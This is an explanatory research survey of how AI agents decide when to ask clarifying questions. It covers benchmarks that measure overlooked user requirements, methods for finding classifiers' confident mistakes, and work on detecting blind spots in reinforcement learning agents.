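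GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.6% of the tasks. Of its 321 failures, 303 were on the half of the tasks where it should simply have acted. It failed 14% of those tasks and under 1% of the tasks where it needed to ask or propose a change. The prompt was part of the problem. On a related set of paired tasks, spelling out the required form of the response raised the share of pairs with both decisions right from 76.7% to 98.3%.

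A current model can usually tell whether a known gap in its information matters. But these prompts both described the gap and gave the model the option to ask, and an ordinary request does neither. The results don't show which of the two matters more.

### What an unasked fact costs

A count of questions treats a trivial omission and a disastrous one alike. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang and colleagues (a different team) built a planning benchmark called Ask2Decide that puts a price on every hidden fact. The price is the minimax regret of not knowing whether the fact holds:

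regret(h) = min over plans x of max{loss of x without h, loss of x with h}

Here h is the hidden fact. A plan's loss is 0 if it is the best possible plan, 1 if nobody could carry it out, and otherwise the fraction by which it is worse than the best plan, capped at 1.

Suppose a van's shortest delivery route is 100 km and brings it back at 11:00. The operator knows that the van has to be back by 10:00, and the shortest route that meets this deadline is 112 km. The 100 km route has a loss of 0 without the deadline and 1 with it. The 112 km route has a loss of 0.12 without the deadline and 0 with it. The longer route is safer because its largest possible loss is 0.12, which is the deadline's regret. If the 100 km route brought the van back at 9:30, it would be best with or without the deadline and the regret would be 0, as with the twins described earlier.

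A fact can make the outcome worse without being worth asking about. In a task about blending candy, learning the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best achievable profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so the regret is 0. Learning the true price of maltose lowers the best achievable profit from $5,110 to $2,800 and also changes the best blend, so the regret is 0.093.

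The regret from not knowing a fact also depends on what other information the agent has. In a task about shared rides, not knowing one vehicle's deadline causes a regret of 0.353 for an agent that has only the records, but 0.007 for one that has all the other hidden facts. Not knowing the 25-minute limit on each ride causes a regret of 0 with only the records and 0.141 with the other facts. An agent that uses only the records to rule out questions one at a time would therefore never ask about the ride limit.

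These figures assume an agent that knows the fact might hold and guards against it. An agent that never considers a deadline has no reason to choose the 112 km route, so it sends the van on the 100 km route and its loss is 1, not 0.12. The figure for a fact can therefore greatly understate the loss to an agent that doesn't represent it.

The results for the four models fit this. The table shows the share of relevant facts and twins that each model learned before submitting its first plan, how often that plan was impossible to carry out, and its average loss with and without the hidden facts.

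| Model | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned | First plan unworkable | Loss, facts hidden | Loss, all facts given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52% | 41% | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39% | 32% | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 38% | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 3% | 0% | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

GPT-6.1 Sol planned almost perfectly when it had all the facts, so nearly all of its loss came from facts it had not learned. The models learned some facts by luck, because the operator occasionally volunteered them. Counting only facts that a question targeted, GPT-6.1 Sol found 39% of the relevant facts and 27% of their irrelevant twins. On 17 of the larger tasks, it learned slightly more of the twins than of the relevant facts.

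The models clearly missed some high-regret facts, since most of the loss came from plans that nobody could carry out. Tang and colleagues compare relevant facts only with twins and do not sort the relevant ones by regret, so it is unknown whether the models were better at finding high-regret facts than low-regret ones. Tang and colleagues already have a regret value for every fact, so they could check this without running new tests.

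Rejections helped a lot. After up to two revisions, the average loss of the three models that asked regularly fell to between 0.42 and 0.45. GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked only 0.6 questions per task, improved from 0.98 to 0.62. An agent learns from a rejection that its understanding of the problem is wrong, which the dinner assistant never learned. But people explain rejections less fully than simulated operators do. In 79 sessions with 19 participants playing the operator, replies to a wrong plan left out the fact needed to correct it 43% of the time, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated operator. The researchers used these sessions to build a more realistic simulated operator, which produced the results in the table.

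Only about a third of the 235 hidden facts could be missing features in this report's sense, meaning something the agent's model of the problem lacks. These are the 25% that add a constraint and the 9% that change the goal of the plan. Another 48% change a number that the records could already hold, such as a vehicle's return time, and 18% make something unavailable. The task authors or a script wrote the facts, and the human operators worked from the same notes, so the operators could not contribute a fact that the authors had not thought of.

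Every fact concerns a named object, so that the agent can learn it by asking a specific question. The operator does not answer open questions such as "any other constraints?", because the agent could then learn everything at once. This rule makes sense in a test of how well agents choose their questions, but it also rules out the one question that would help an agent that doesn't know what it is missing.

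### Users with a preset list

A model can ask too many questions as well as too few, and *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures both problems. Its simulated user has a short list of preferences, just enough to settle what a request means. For a request about senior employees, the preferences might be that "senior" refers to age and that the threshold is 50. The user reveals a preference when the model asks about it or gets it wrong, and answers any other question with "Please proceed with your best judgment".

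The requests come from three existing datasets of ambiguous questions, database queries and charts. The lists average between 1.2 and 1.6 items. The table shows GPT-5.4's results on the factual questions, which again come from AmbigQA. The first three columns are averages per conversation. A clean conversation has none of the three problems.

| Prompt | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Clean conversations |
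| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No guidance | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
| Ask when the request is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
| Tuned prompt | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |

A simple instruction to ask clarifying questions removed about two-thirds of the wrong assumptions. The model could evidently raise many of these ambiguities but did not by default. However, the instruction also lengthened the average conversation from 1.9 to 4.2 turns, and the model kept returning to points the user had already settled. When neither model had any guidance, Claude Opus 4.6 behaved much like GPT-5.4, and 30.5% of its conversations were clean.

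The count of irrelevant questions should be interpreted with more caution, because it includes every question about something outside the preset list, on the assumption that the user would accept any reasonable choice there. That is true of the simulated user by definition, but a real diner might need a quiet restaurant, and a question about noise would still count as irrelevant if the list's author had not thought of noise.

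The size of the penalty depends on how far the conversation has got. An irrelevant question counts as

1 / I^(1 − r/n)

where I is the number of sensible readings of the request, n is the number of items on the list and r is the number already settled. With two readings and one item, an irrelevant question counts as 0.5 before the user settles that item and as 1 afterwards. If a request had an unlimited number of readings, early questions would carry no penalty at all. To avoid this, Dutta and colleagues propose limiting such requests to "critical and commonly intended interpretations over peripheral ones". An unusual need is the kind of thing this limit would exclude.

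The tuned prompt may carry the same bias. It came from an automated review of 600 conversations, which used counts of wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions to identify mistakes. The paper lists asking whether to filter the data in a way the request did not mention as one type of mistake, but some real users would want such a filter and welcome the question. The tuning could teach a model to avoid questions about anything its designers left out, as could the training method that rewarded questions for splitting a pool of hypotheses.

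### Where the hidden requirements come from

In shopping tests, agents do worse when users leave requirements unstated. In *τ-Rec-Books* (2026), agents succeeded in 97.5% of tasks when the simulated reader volunteered all the requirements and in 28.3% when the agent had to draw them out. Asking more questions does not necessarily close the gap. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 asked the shopper something in every task, usually at the start, but met only about 70% of the requirements left out of the request, compared with 88.1% of those it included. Models that searched first and asked in only 10–20% of tasks did about as well on the unstated requirements.

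These scores cover only the requirements that the designers recorded, so they can miss what a user wants. *PersonaCUABench* takes its 74 computer tasks and their 313 requirements from two existing benchmarks, but its simulated users rewrite each request in their own words and sometimes add a condition. One older user wanted confirmation of a fixed price before the agent sent a job offer, and the model MiniMax M3 stopped before sending it. The user rated the result 5 out of 5, but the benchmark scored the run as a failure because the original instruction was to send the offer. Stops that the user had requested accounted for 11.2% of the runs that lost points.

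The satisfaction rating is useful because it can reflect a need that the checklist lacks. But it is limited to what a language model can infer when it plays each user from a profile of 37 attributes that the researchers selected. Only 24% of the 609 questions the agents asked concerned a requirement that the user had left out. Neither forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a question nor showing it the user's profile recovered the lost performance.

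*AcCoRD* (2026) includes preferences that users do not know they have until the conversation brings them out. Users cannot state these when asked directly, so the agent has to show them relevant information first. Similarly, when Saracay and colleagues gave agents in their shopping study the full catalogue descriptions of items that came up in conversation, the simulated shoppers' preferences became substantially more complete and the recommendations improved.

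The clearest sign that models and test designers miss the same things comes from finance. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) contains 173 questions with more than one defensible answer, all about company reports. For example, Meta's 2023 operating income was $46.75 billion for the whole company but $62.87 billion for its main segment. The researchers sorted the ambiguities into five categories and checked whether models asked about the right one.

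| Category | Example of the ambiguity | Questions in the benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entity | Whole company or one segment | 94 |
| Metric | Standard or adjusted profit | 63 |
| Recognition policy | Revenue counted at one moment or over time | 9 |
| Period | Fiscal or calendar year | 7 |
| Filing version | Original or amended report | 0 |

The five models in this comparison almost always asked about the right category when the ambiguity concerned the entity, metric or period, but none ever asked about recognition policy. When asked about General Electric's revenue, for example, the models gave one figure without asking whether the user wanted the total, $67.95 billion, or only the revenue recognised at a single point in time, $26.79 billion.

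Nine questions are too few for a firm conclusion, and a review found most of them somewhat artificial because neither answer was the total a non-expert would expect. But two human annotators never asked about recognition policy either. In another check, five annotators saw only the question and the relevant passage, and they reported noticing a second defensible answer in fewer than 8% of their responses. Human reviewers may therefore miss what a model leaves out.

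GPT-5 wrote the benchmark's questions from separate instructions for each category, which were meant to stop it favouring the easy ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the categories are unbalanced because current models struggle to produce examples of the rarer ones. Telling GPT-5 which category to ask about raised its accuracy from 34% to 46% on a sample of 50 questions, but the gains came mainly from the common categories. The benchmark contains no questions about filing versions, so a model loses no points for never asking whether a company has amended its report.

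## Finding a classifier's confident mistakes

Researchers who test classifiers have long faced the problem that their tests miss some errors. A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as hateful and harmless web pages, and usually gives a confidence with each decision. Errors made with low confidence are known unknowns, while those made with high confidence are unknown unknowns, which the usual checks miss. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* gives the example of a system that asks a person to check a photo when it is unsure whether the photo shows a cat, but not when it is certain.

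### Where the usual checks look

Uncertainty sampling, the standard way to choose cases for a person to label, picks those where the classifier is least certain. A page with a 60% score for hate speech has 0.97 bits of uncertainty, one with a 1% score has 0.08, and one with a score of 0 has none. Labeling borderline pages is useful because errors are most common there. But a kind of hate speech missing from the training data can score close to 0, so it is ranked among the last to be labeled, and the labeling budget runs out before anyone checks it. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, mention two real examples of rare hate speech, one against dwarves and one against data miners.

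Reading pages at random avoids this bias but takes far too long. Suppose 0.1% of web pages are hateful, and the classifier is right about 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones. Out of 20,000 pages, 20 are hateful, and the classifier misses one of them. A reader therefore needs about 20,000 pages on average to find one miss, and about 60,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Skipping the pages the classifier flagged saves only 5% of the reading, because it flags about 1,000 of the 20,000 pages, nearly all of them harmless.

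Waiting for someone to report the errors doesn't work either. A bank learns about missed fraud when the customer complains, but when a hateful page passes as harmless, usually nobody tells the firm that runs the classifier.

### Paying people to beat the machine

Attenberg and colleagues paid workers on Mechanical Turk, a site for small online tasks, to find web pages that a classifier would get wrong. Their first design offered 1 cent for every five addresses and up to 50 cents for each page the classifier had misjudged. Trusted people decided which pages counted, but this took from a few minutes to a few hours, so workers couldn't tell whether their approach was working.

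The second design showed workers the classifier's decision immediately. They responded by submitting harmless pages that the classifier had flagged as hateful, which were much easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. Some also cheated by submitting random pages and claiming the classifier was wrong about them.

The researchers then split the work into two tasks, one for offensive pages that the classifier passed and one for harmless pages that it flagged. This let them reject irrelevant submissions quickly. They also tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence, so an error at nearly 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents and an error at 75% earned less. This gave workers a reason to search among pages the classifier was confident about, which uncertainty sampling doesn't select.

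For comparison, student interns inspected a sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence scores, which turns up more errors than a random sample. The classifier had mislabeled more than 25% of the pages workers submitted for adult content, against 16% of the sampled pages, and 27% against 9% for hate speech. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had labeled the page harmless with 100% confidence, whereas most errors in the sample were near misses.

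The comparison leaves out pages that workers looked at but didn't submit, so it is a poor measure of their total effort. The error rate is also not the best measure of success. Attenberg and colleagues point out that checking only borderline pages would have raised the students' rate too, but that all the errors would have been known unknowns.

New classifiers trained only on the pages the workers found learned to tell the offensive ones from the harmless ones quite accurately, which would be hard if the pages had nothing in common. Classifiers trained on the errors the workers found did poorly on the errors the students found, and vice versa, so the two searches had exposed different weaknesses.

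In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, Ipeirotis said that machines treat the data at hand as the whole world, while people can think of examples that the data lacks. His team was by then asking financial analysts to come up with forms of misconduct that nobody had caught yet.

### Letting an algorithm choose where to look

In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) reduced the person's job to labelling cases that an algorithm selects. Their example is a classifier whose training pictures show only black dogs and only white or brown cats. Colour alone separates the two, so the classifier may learn to ignore noses and whiskers. It would then label a white dog "cat" with high confidence. It would probably make the same mistake with other white dogs, so finding one error helps locate others.

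The method takes every picture that the classifier called a cat with a confidence above 0.65 and groups the pictures by the similarity of their features and confidence scores. It then has to decide which group to check next. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. The algorithm starts by checking one picture from each group. After that, in its basic form, it picks the group with the highest value of

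average reward + √(2 ln N / n)

N is the total number of checks so far and n is the number in that group. The first term favours groups where checks have found errors, and the second favours groups with few checks. If each error has a reward of 1 and labels are free, the scores after ten checks might be:

| Group | Checks | Errors found | Average reward | Second term | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
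| Mostly brown dogs | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.07 | 1.82 |
| Mostly white cats | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Mostly white chihuahuas | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.52 | 2.02 |

The next picture to check is a chihuahua, although the brown dogs have produced more errors so far. The full method also gives older checks less weight as a group runs out of pictures. In the paper's own experiment, the algorithm checked white chihuahuas often until none were left, and largely avoided white cats, which resembled the training data.

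Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on three collections of text and 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs. They created unknown unknowns by removing parts of the training data or, in one case, by training on reviews of electronics and testing on reviews of books. The errors clustered, and the entropy of their distribution across groups was 32–37% lower than with random groups of the same sizes. The complete method also collected more reward than checking random cases, the least certain cases or the cases least like the training data. However, it could request labels for 20% of the confident predictions, which would be 1,000 labels for 5,000 predictions.

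A search that keeps returning to places with known errors can find nearly the same error repeatedly. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, looked at the first five errors that an ideal version of the bandit would find among the pictures. Most were similar-looking tabby cats near a cage. Their alternative scores a set of errors by how much of the test data resembles them, so a second similar tabby adds little. Their search beat the bandit by 24–46% on this measure, as expected, since the bandit was designed for a different goal. Their goal suits a search for overlooked needs, because ten diners who need quiet reveal only one gap, and a diner who needs step-free access reveals another.

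Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, object to the definition of an unknown unknown. A classifier that is 65% confident should be wrong 35% of the time, so errors just above a threshold of 0.65 may show only that its confidence is accurate. They argue for searching for places where errors are more common than the confidence implies. Likewise, if the dinner assistant gives noise a 0.05 probability of mattering and one diner in twenty needs quiet, it is well calibrated. But an assistant with no noise feature acts as though the probability were 0, so every diner who needs quiet is evidence of overconfidence.

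Maurer and Bennette also reran Bansal and Weld's search on the same four collections and found that simply checking the least certain cases scored higher than the search, contrary to the original result. One reason is that any error near confident predictions raises the coverage score, even if the classifier had low confidence in the mistaken prediction itself.

*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019) combines the algorithm with human imagination. The method summarises a classifier's confident predictions as simple rules and asks workers for a case that contradicts one. A rule such as "if the animal is white, it is a cat" would lead most people to think of a white dog. A bandit algorithm picks the most promising rules to show. In tests on three datasets, the method found unknown unknowns more efficiently than the best earlier method.

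### When the features can't describe the errors

Lakkaraju and colleagues assume that the available features can describe the errors. Without such features, finding one error does not help find others, and no algorithm can do better than blind search. The white-dog example meets this condition because the data include whiskers and nose shape, although the classifier ignores them because it has a bad estimate of which features matter.

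The search can use features that the classifier lacks, though, which gives an outside auditor an advantage. Suppose 10% of the dinner assistant's bookings fail because of noise. If an auditor groups the bookings by cost and distance, each group may contain about 10% failures, which gives the algorithm no basis for choosing among them. Adding each restaurant's noise level would put nearly all the failures in the loud groups, but the auditor has to think of noise to add it.

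Exploratory machine learning automates part of this step by trying out new features. *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns* (Zhang, Zhao and Zhou, 2020) describes a clinic that has no CT scanner and sees patients with a cough and shortness of breath. Its doctors diagnose them with asthma or pneumonia. Some patients have lung cancer, but only a scan would reveal it, so no patient is recorded as having cancer and a classifier trained on the clinic's records can't predict it. Asking the same doctors for more labels won't help, because they don't have the scans.

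The method starts with a classifier that can decline to decide. In the experiments, the researchers set its threshold so that about 95% of the decisions it made were correct. If the classifier declines too often, the system treats this as a sign of a missing category and buys measurements of new candidate features. It spends the same amount in each round, split evenly among the remaining candidates, and then drops the less useful half. With eight candidates and money for 2,400 measurements, it would buy 100 measurements per candidate in the first round, 200 for each of the remaining four in the second and 400 for each of the last two in the third. The selected feature gets 700 measurements, compared with 300 if the money were split evenly among all eight. The system then trains a new classifier with the added feature and uses it for the cases that the first one declined.

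The benefit depended on how good the original features were. In a test on handwritten digits with the largest budget, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 87.0% when the system started with the least informative features, but fell from 93.4% to 92.5% when it started with the best ones. In another test, the training data labelled jogging as either walking or running, and the system could add a second motion sensor to the one it had. For eight of the nine starting points, it chose one of the two most useful sensors.

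Exploratory learning assumes that confident predictions are correct. Zhang, Zhao and Zhou argue that when features are missing, confident errors are intractable unless someone can supply the right labels without those features. Guided exploration of the kind Lakkaraju and colleagues developed finds confident errors when the features are sufficient, and exploratory learning finds missing features when their absence makes the classifier unsure. The dinner assistant lacks a feature but is still certain, so neither method would catch its mistake. An agent that acts can be just as confidently wrong if two situations that need different actions look identical to it. Exploratory learning also requires the missing feature to be on the list of candidates, so someone must already have thought of the CT scan.

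### Confident errors in language models

These classifiers are small and old, but language models make confident errors too. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model repeats the same wrong answer in 15 further samples. Larger Qwen2.5 and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors.

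A common way to detect errors is to measure how much a model's sampled answers disagree. Given one right and one wrong answer, this check would identify the wrong one 82–92% of the time if the error varied between samples, but only 36–54% of the time if the error was self-consistent, meaning the model repeated it across samples. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Systems such as BED-LLM, which estimate uncertainty from a model's own guesses, face a similar risk when all the guesses share the same mistake.

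A second model can help find these mistakes. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues used this small overlap to improve detection. They fed one model's answers to a second model and looked for signs of error in the second model's internal activity. The overlap may be larger for needs that users don't mention. In *FinInteract*, none of the five models asked about recognition policy, so swapping one for another would not have helped.

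Models sometimes make confident errors on questions they can answer correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) took questions that three small models reliably answered correctly and changed the surrounding prompt until the models got some of them wrong. The models gave some of these wrong answers with high certainty, and methods that reduced errors on average did disproportionately badly on these confident errors. A language model that can list noise as a concern but books a restaurant without asking may have a similar fault.

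Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, link confident errors to failures to ask for clarification. They gave five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version that left out the main thing the question was about. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer in 33.7% of the incomplete cases. When they did answer the incomplete questions, 52.0% of their answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions.

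The wording of the answers gave users little warning of mistakes. Across both versions, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing. The models asked clarifying questions far more often than the models in Su and Cardie's study, but "this chief" leaves an obvious gap, while a request to book a dinner looks complete without any mention of noise.

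Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models hallucinate because training and tests reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a request for clarification, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while a clarifying question earns 0. They recommend changing how existing benchmarks score uncertain responses, because adding separate hallucination tests would leave the incentive to guess in place.

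The more recent *ProbeLLM* (2026) searches for errors by alternating between trying new topics and examining individual ones more closely, much as the bandit balances untested groups against productive ones. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) uses feedback from earlier tests of a meeting assistant to choose the next ones, and found 2.5 times as many failures per test as random probing. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (2025) searches for factual errors on a fixed budget, but its results depend on the questions it starts with.

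Language models can also do some of the workers' job. Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024), in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, asked people and GPT-3.5 to examine confident errors made by smaller text classifiers. Both had to suggest why an error had happened, think of a different cause that might produce other errors, and write new training examples for each cause. Retraining on GPT-3.5's examples reduced the number of confident errors by 22.4%, and retraining on people's examples by 15.8%. People still did better on some tasks familiar to them.

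### Preferences have no answer key

Outsiders could search for a questioner's confident mistakes in the same way. A developer could pay people to invent diners whose needs the dinner assistant would miss, and pay the most when the assistant makes a bad booking with full confidence. Someone would probably think of a diner with a hearing aid who can't follow a conversation in a loud room, a case the assistant could not produce itself. Judging by the failed designs of Beat the Machine, participants should see the booking straight away, and a flat bonus would attract easy cases, such as a diner who wanted somewhere two streets closer.

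The results are much harder to check. Attenberg and colleagues assume that the truth about a page "would not be in dispute if known", so a trained judge can decide whether a submission counts. The newer searches also need a way to check answers. *Evaluation-as-Search* uses the meeting transcripts, and *ProbeLLM* uses a verifier that accepts or rejects each answer. No third party can look up whether a particular diner needs quiet. A judge could decide only whether an invented need is plausible, and might reject unusual ones, much as the robot's filter was likely to remove the grandmother's bowl. The diner isn't always a reliable source either, since people sometimes need to see examples before they can say what they prefer.

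Finding a gap also improves the assistant less than it improves a classifier. If someone finds that a classifier misses hatred of dwarves, the developer can add labelled examples, and the corrected classifier can apply what it learns to similar pages. A developer who learns that the assistant ignores noise can add a noise feature, but the assistant still has to ask each diner whether noise matters.

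## An agent that cannot tell an ambulance from other traffic

People who search for a classifier's confident mistakes usually try to work out what caused them. But an agent can benefit from reports of its mistakes even if nobody explains them, because it can learn which situations it tends to get wrong and ask for help in them.

Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for finding blind spots in agents that learn from rewards which action to take in each state. Their example is a self-driving car trained in a simulator that has no emergency vehicles. In their longer version of the study, *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2020), an ambulance and a big white car look identical to this agent. It should pull over only for the ambulance, but it keeps driving in both cases. More practice in the simulator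 won't help, since the simulator contains no ambulances.

### One bad report and a hundred good ones

A state in the agent's representation is a blind spot if the agent's action there is unacceptable in at least one real state that matches it:

B(s) = 1 if A(r, π(s)) = 1 for at least one real state r that matches s

Here s is the state as the agent represents it, and π(s) is the action the agent takes. A is 1 if that action is unacceptable in the real state r, and 0 otherwise. A helper who can see r supplies the value of A.

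Under this definition, good reports can never prove that a state is safe, although one report of an unacceptable action proves that it is a blind spot. Suppose the agent considers it equally likely that no big white vehicle is an ambulance and that one in 200 is. Even if one in 200 is, there is a 61% chance that the next 100 include no ambulance. So 100 good reports lower the probability of a blind spot only from 50% to 38%.

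Software that looks for unusual inputs would not catch the ambulance either. It needs features that set the ambulance apart, and this agent represents the ambulance as just another big white car.

### From reports to a map

The helper gives feedback through corrections or demonstrations, as in the work on side effects. When the helper demonstrates the task, the agent compares each of the helper's actions with what it would have done. A mismatch is weaker evidence than a correction, because the helper might change lanes when staying in the same lane would have been just as safe.

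To combine conflicting reports, the method uses an algorithm that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. The algorithm starts with a rough guess about which states are blind spots. It uses that guess to estimate how often blind spots and safe states produce mismatches, revises the guess using those rates, and repeats until the estimates settle. Suppose it estimates that 20% of states are blind spots, and that mismatches occur 40% of the time in blind spots and 2% of the time in safe states. A state with one mismatch in three reports then has a 65% probability of being a blind spot, although a majority vote would classify it as safe. For corrections, the researchers fix the rate of bad reports in safe states at 0, so one bad report is again enough to prove that a state is a blind spot.

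A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, then extends these labels to states the agent has not visited, giving every state a probability of being a blind spot. Blind spots are rare, so a classifier could score well by calling every state safe. To prevent this, the researchers repeat the blind-spot examples during training, then choose a cut-off that makes the share of predicted blind spots match the estimated share. The agent follows its own policy until it reaches a state whose probability exceeds the cut-off. It then asks the helper for the best action, takes it and carries on.

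### Bad fruit and copper pipes

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method with a simulated helper on altered versions of two simple video games. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. The test version adds bad fruit, and the agent loses 100 points if it stands directly under one. In Flappy Bird, the agent steers a bird between pipes. The test version makes some pipes copper, and the agent loses 100 points if it flies high near them. The agent can't see the type of fruit or the material of the pipe.

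The table shows Ramakrishnan and colleagues' results for Flappy Bird. A strict helper accepts only the best action, while a lenient one objects only to seriously bad ones. In the last row, the helper also reviewed each mismatch and said whether the agent's own action would have been acceptable.

| When the agent asks | Reward, strict helper | Time spent asking | Reward, lenient helper | Time spent asking |
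| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always | 12.69 | 100% | 12.66 | 100% |
| Never | −318.77 | 0% | −316.17 | 0% |
| Map from corrections | −147.21 | 21% | −125.44 | 14% |
| Map from demonstrations | −197.84 | 20% | −186.46 | 23% |
| Map from reviewed demonstrations | −151.15 | 25% | −373.46 | 5% |

With the lenient helper, the agent using the map from corrections asked only 14% of the time but closed 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking. It still lost far more points than an agent that always asked.

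The agent did worse with reviewed demonstrations from a lenient helper than if it had never asked. The demonstrator flew low from the start, and on review the helper accepted the agent's different choices in those early states, so the map marked those states as safe. The agent then flew high without asking and lost many points.

Corrections cover the states the agent's own choices lead to, while demonstrations cover the states a competent helper visits. In Catcher, a good demonstrator moves away from bad fruit early, so the agent sees few examples close to it. With a lenient helper, corrections had an F1 score of 0.52 on unvisited states, compared with 0.27 for demonstrations. The F1 score combines the share of blind spots found with the share of alarms that were correct. With a strict helper, the two scores were about equal. Having the helper judge the agent's actions in randomly chosen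 states worked much better than either, scoring 0.70 with the lenient helper and 0.99 with the strict one, but people can't realistically give feedback that way.

Corrections produce no reports from the most dangerous states, because the helper steers the agent away before it reaches them. The agent may therefore not ask if it starts a game in one of those states. In the 2020 version, Ramakrishnan and colleagues largely fixed this problem by estimating where the agent would have ended up without the correction and marking those states too. In real use, corrections would probably also arrive late.

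Better detection of blind spots doesn't guarantee better behaviour. When the demonstrator in Catcher chose any acceptable action instead of the best one, the Dawid–Skene step's accuracy rose from 48% to 93%, but the agent's reward fell from 44.9 to −9.7. The algorithm underestimated how common blind spots were and set the cut-off too high, so the agent asked 15% of the time instead of 29%. These results used 50,000 labels from the helper, far more than a person would want to give.

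### Where to ask, but not what about

The helper answers with an action, such as pulling over. The agent does not learn that the ambulance was the reason, so it has to ask again next time. It also has to ask about ordinary big white cars, because it cannot tell them from ambulances. If one in 200 of these vehicles is an ambulance, 199 of every 200 questions are unnecessary. Changing the agent's policy to follow the helper's answer would be worse, because the agent would then pull over for every big white car.

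Even so, the map can prompt a question that expected information gain would never justify. The agent's hypotheses give it no reason to ask about ambulances, but the reports come from someone who can see them. Suppose the dinner assistant's users often complain about its Friday bookings in the city centre, where restaurants tend to be loud. A map based on those complaints would lead the assistant to check such bookings with the user first. It could only ask something like "is this restaurant all right?", not whether the user needs a quiet room, and a user who didn't know the place was loud might say yes. The method therefore depends on a helper who notices what the agent misses.

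### When nothing visible gives the danger away

The method predicts blind spots in unvisited states by assuming that blind spots correlate with features the agent can see. An agent without an ambulance detector might still notice that trouble tends to involve large white vehicles. Both games provide such clues. In Catcher, bad fruit falls only on the right half of the screen, and the agent can see where each fruit is. In Flappy Bird, the danger comes from copper pipes close to the ground, and the agent can see a pipe's height.

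An unmarked police car that switches on lights behind its grille could break the assumption. Suppose the agent has no feature for the lights, and the car matches ordinary traffic in size, colour and speed. Every state with a car behind the agent is a blind spot, because at least one matching real state contains a police car. If one car in 10,000 is an unmarked police car on a call, bad reports are equally rare in all these states, so the agent can't use the map to rank one above another. It can either ask about no cars or ask about every car, which takes about 10,000 questions for each police car.

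A feature that is only partly correlated with ambulances helps the agent with only some of them. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, give the example of a noisy feature that identifies 30% of ambulances. The agent can learn to hand over control for those, but it would treat the other 70% as ordinary traffic.

Their paper deals mainly with an easier case, in which the agent's sensors record ambulances but the agent learned to ignore them because the simulator had none. The method selects ignored features that help predict what a human driver does. This step also has to discard irrelevant differences. In a driving game, the trees were green in the simulator and red elsewhere. Without the selection step, the system treated red trees as a sign of danger and always gave the human control. With it, the system did almost as well as an ideal policy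 for switching between the agent and the human.

The simulated human had blind spots too, because they had practised only on roads without trucks. The system estimated both drivers' blind spots and gave control to whichever driver was less likely to be in one. Unlike the 2018 method, this one can identify the missing feature, so an agent could in principle ask specifically about ambulances. But the method can find only features that the sensors already record.

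### Inferring what someone cannot see

An outside observer can also work out which features an agent or a person is missing. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for separating mistakes caused by unseen features from mistakes caused by carelessness or poor memory. A colour-blind agent, for example, makes mistakes mainly where colour matters, rather than everywhere as a careless one does. The method uses Bayes' rule to calculate how well each possible combination of unseen features and level of random error explains the observed behaviour.

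In the first test, a simulated agent had to collect green objects and avoid red ones but could not see colour. From 100 observations, the method gave a 70% probability to the correct explanation, that the agent saw its distance from the object but not the object's colour. It estimated the random error rate at 40%, when the true rate was 10%. Estimating this rate was still useful, because a version that fixed it at 1% misclassified random errors as extra blind spots.

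In the second test, people studied three recipes for two minutes and then made 25 dishes from memory in a mock kitchen. The researchers had made salt and sugar indistinguishable. About 24% of all actions were mistakes, and fewer than a third of those involved salt or sugar. The method had to work out which of 14 storage places, three at most, held ingredients that the person could not identify. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a random guess among the 470 possible answers.

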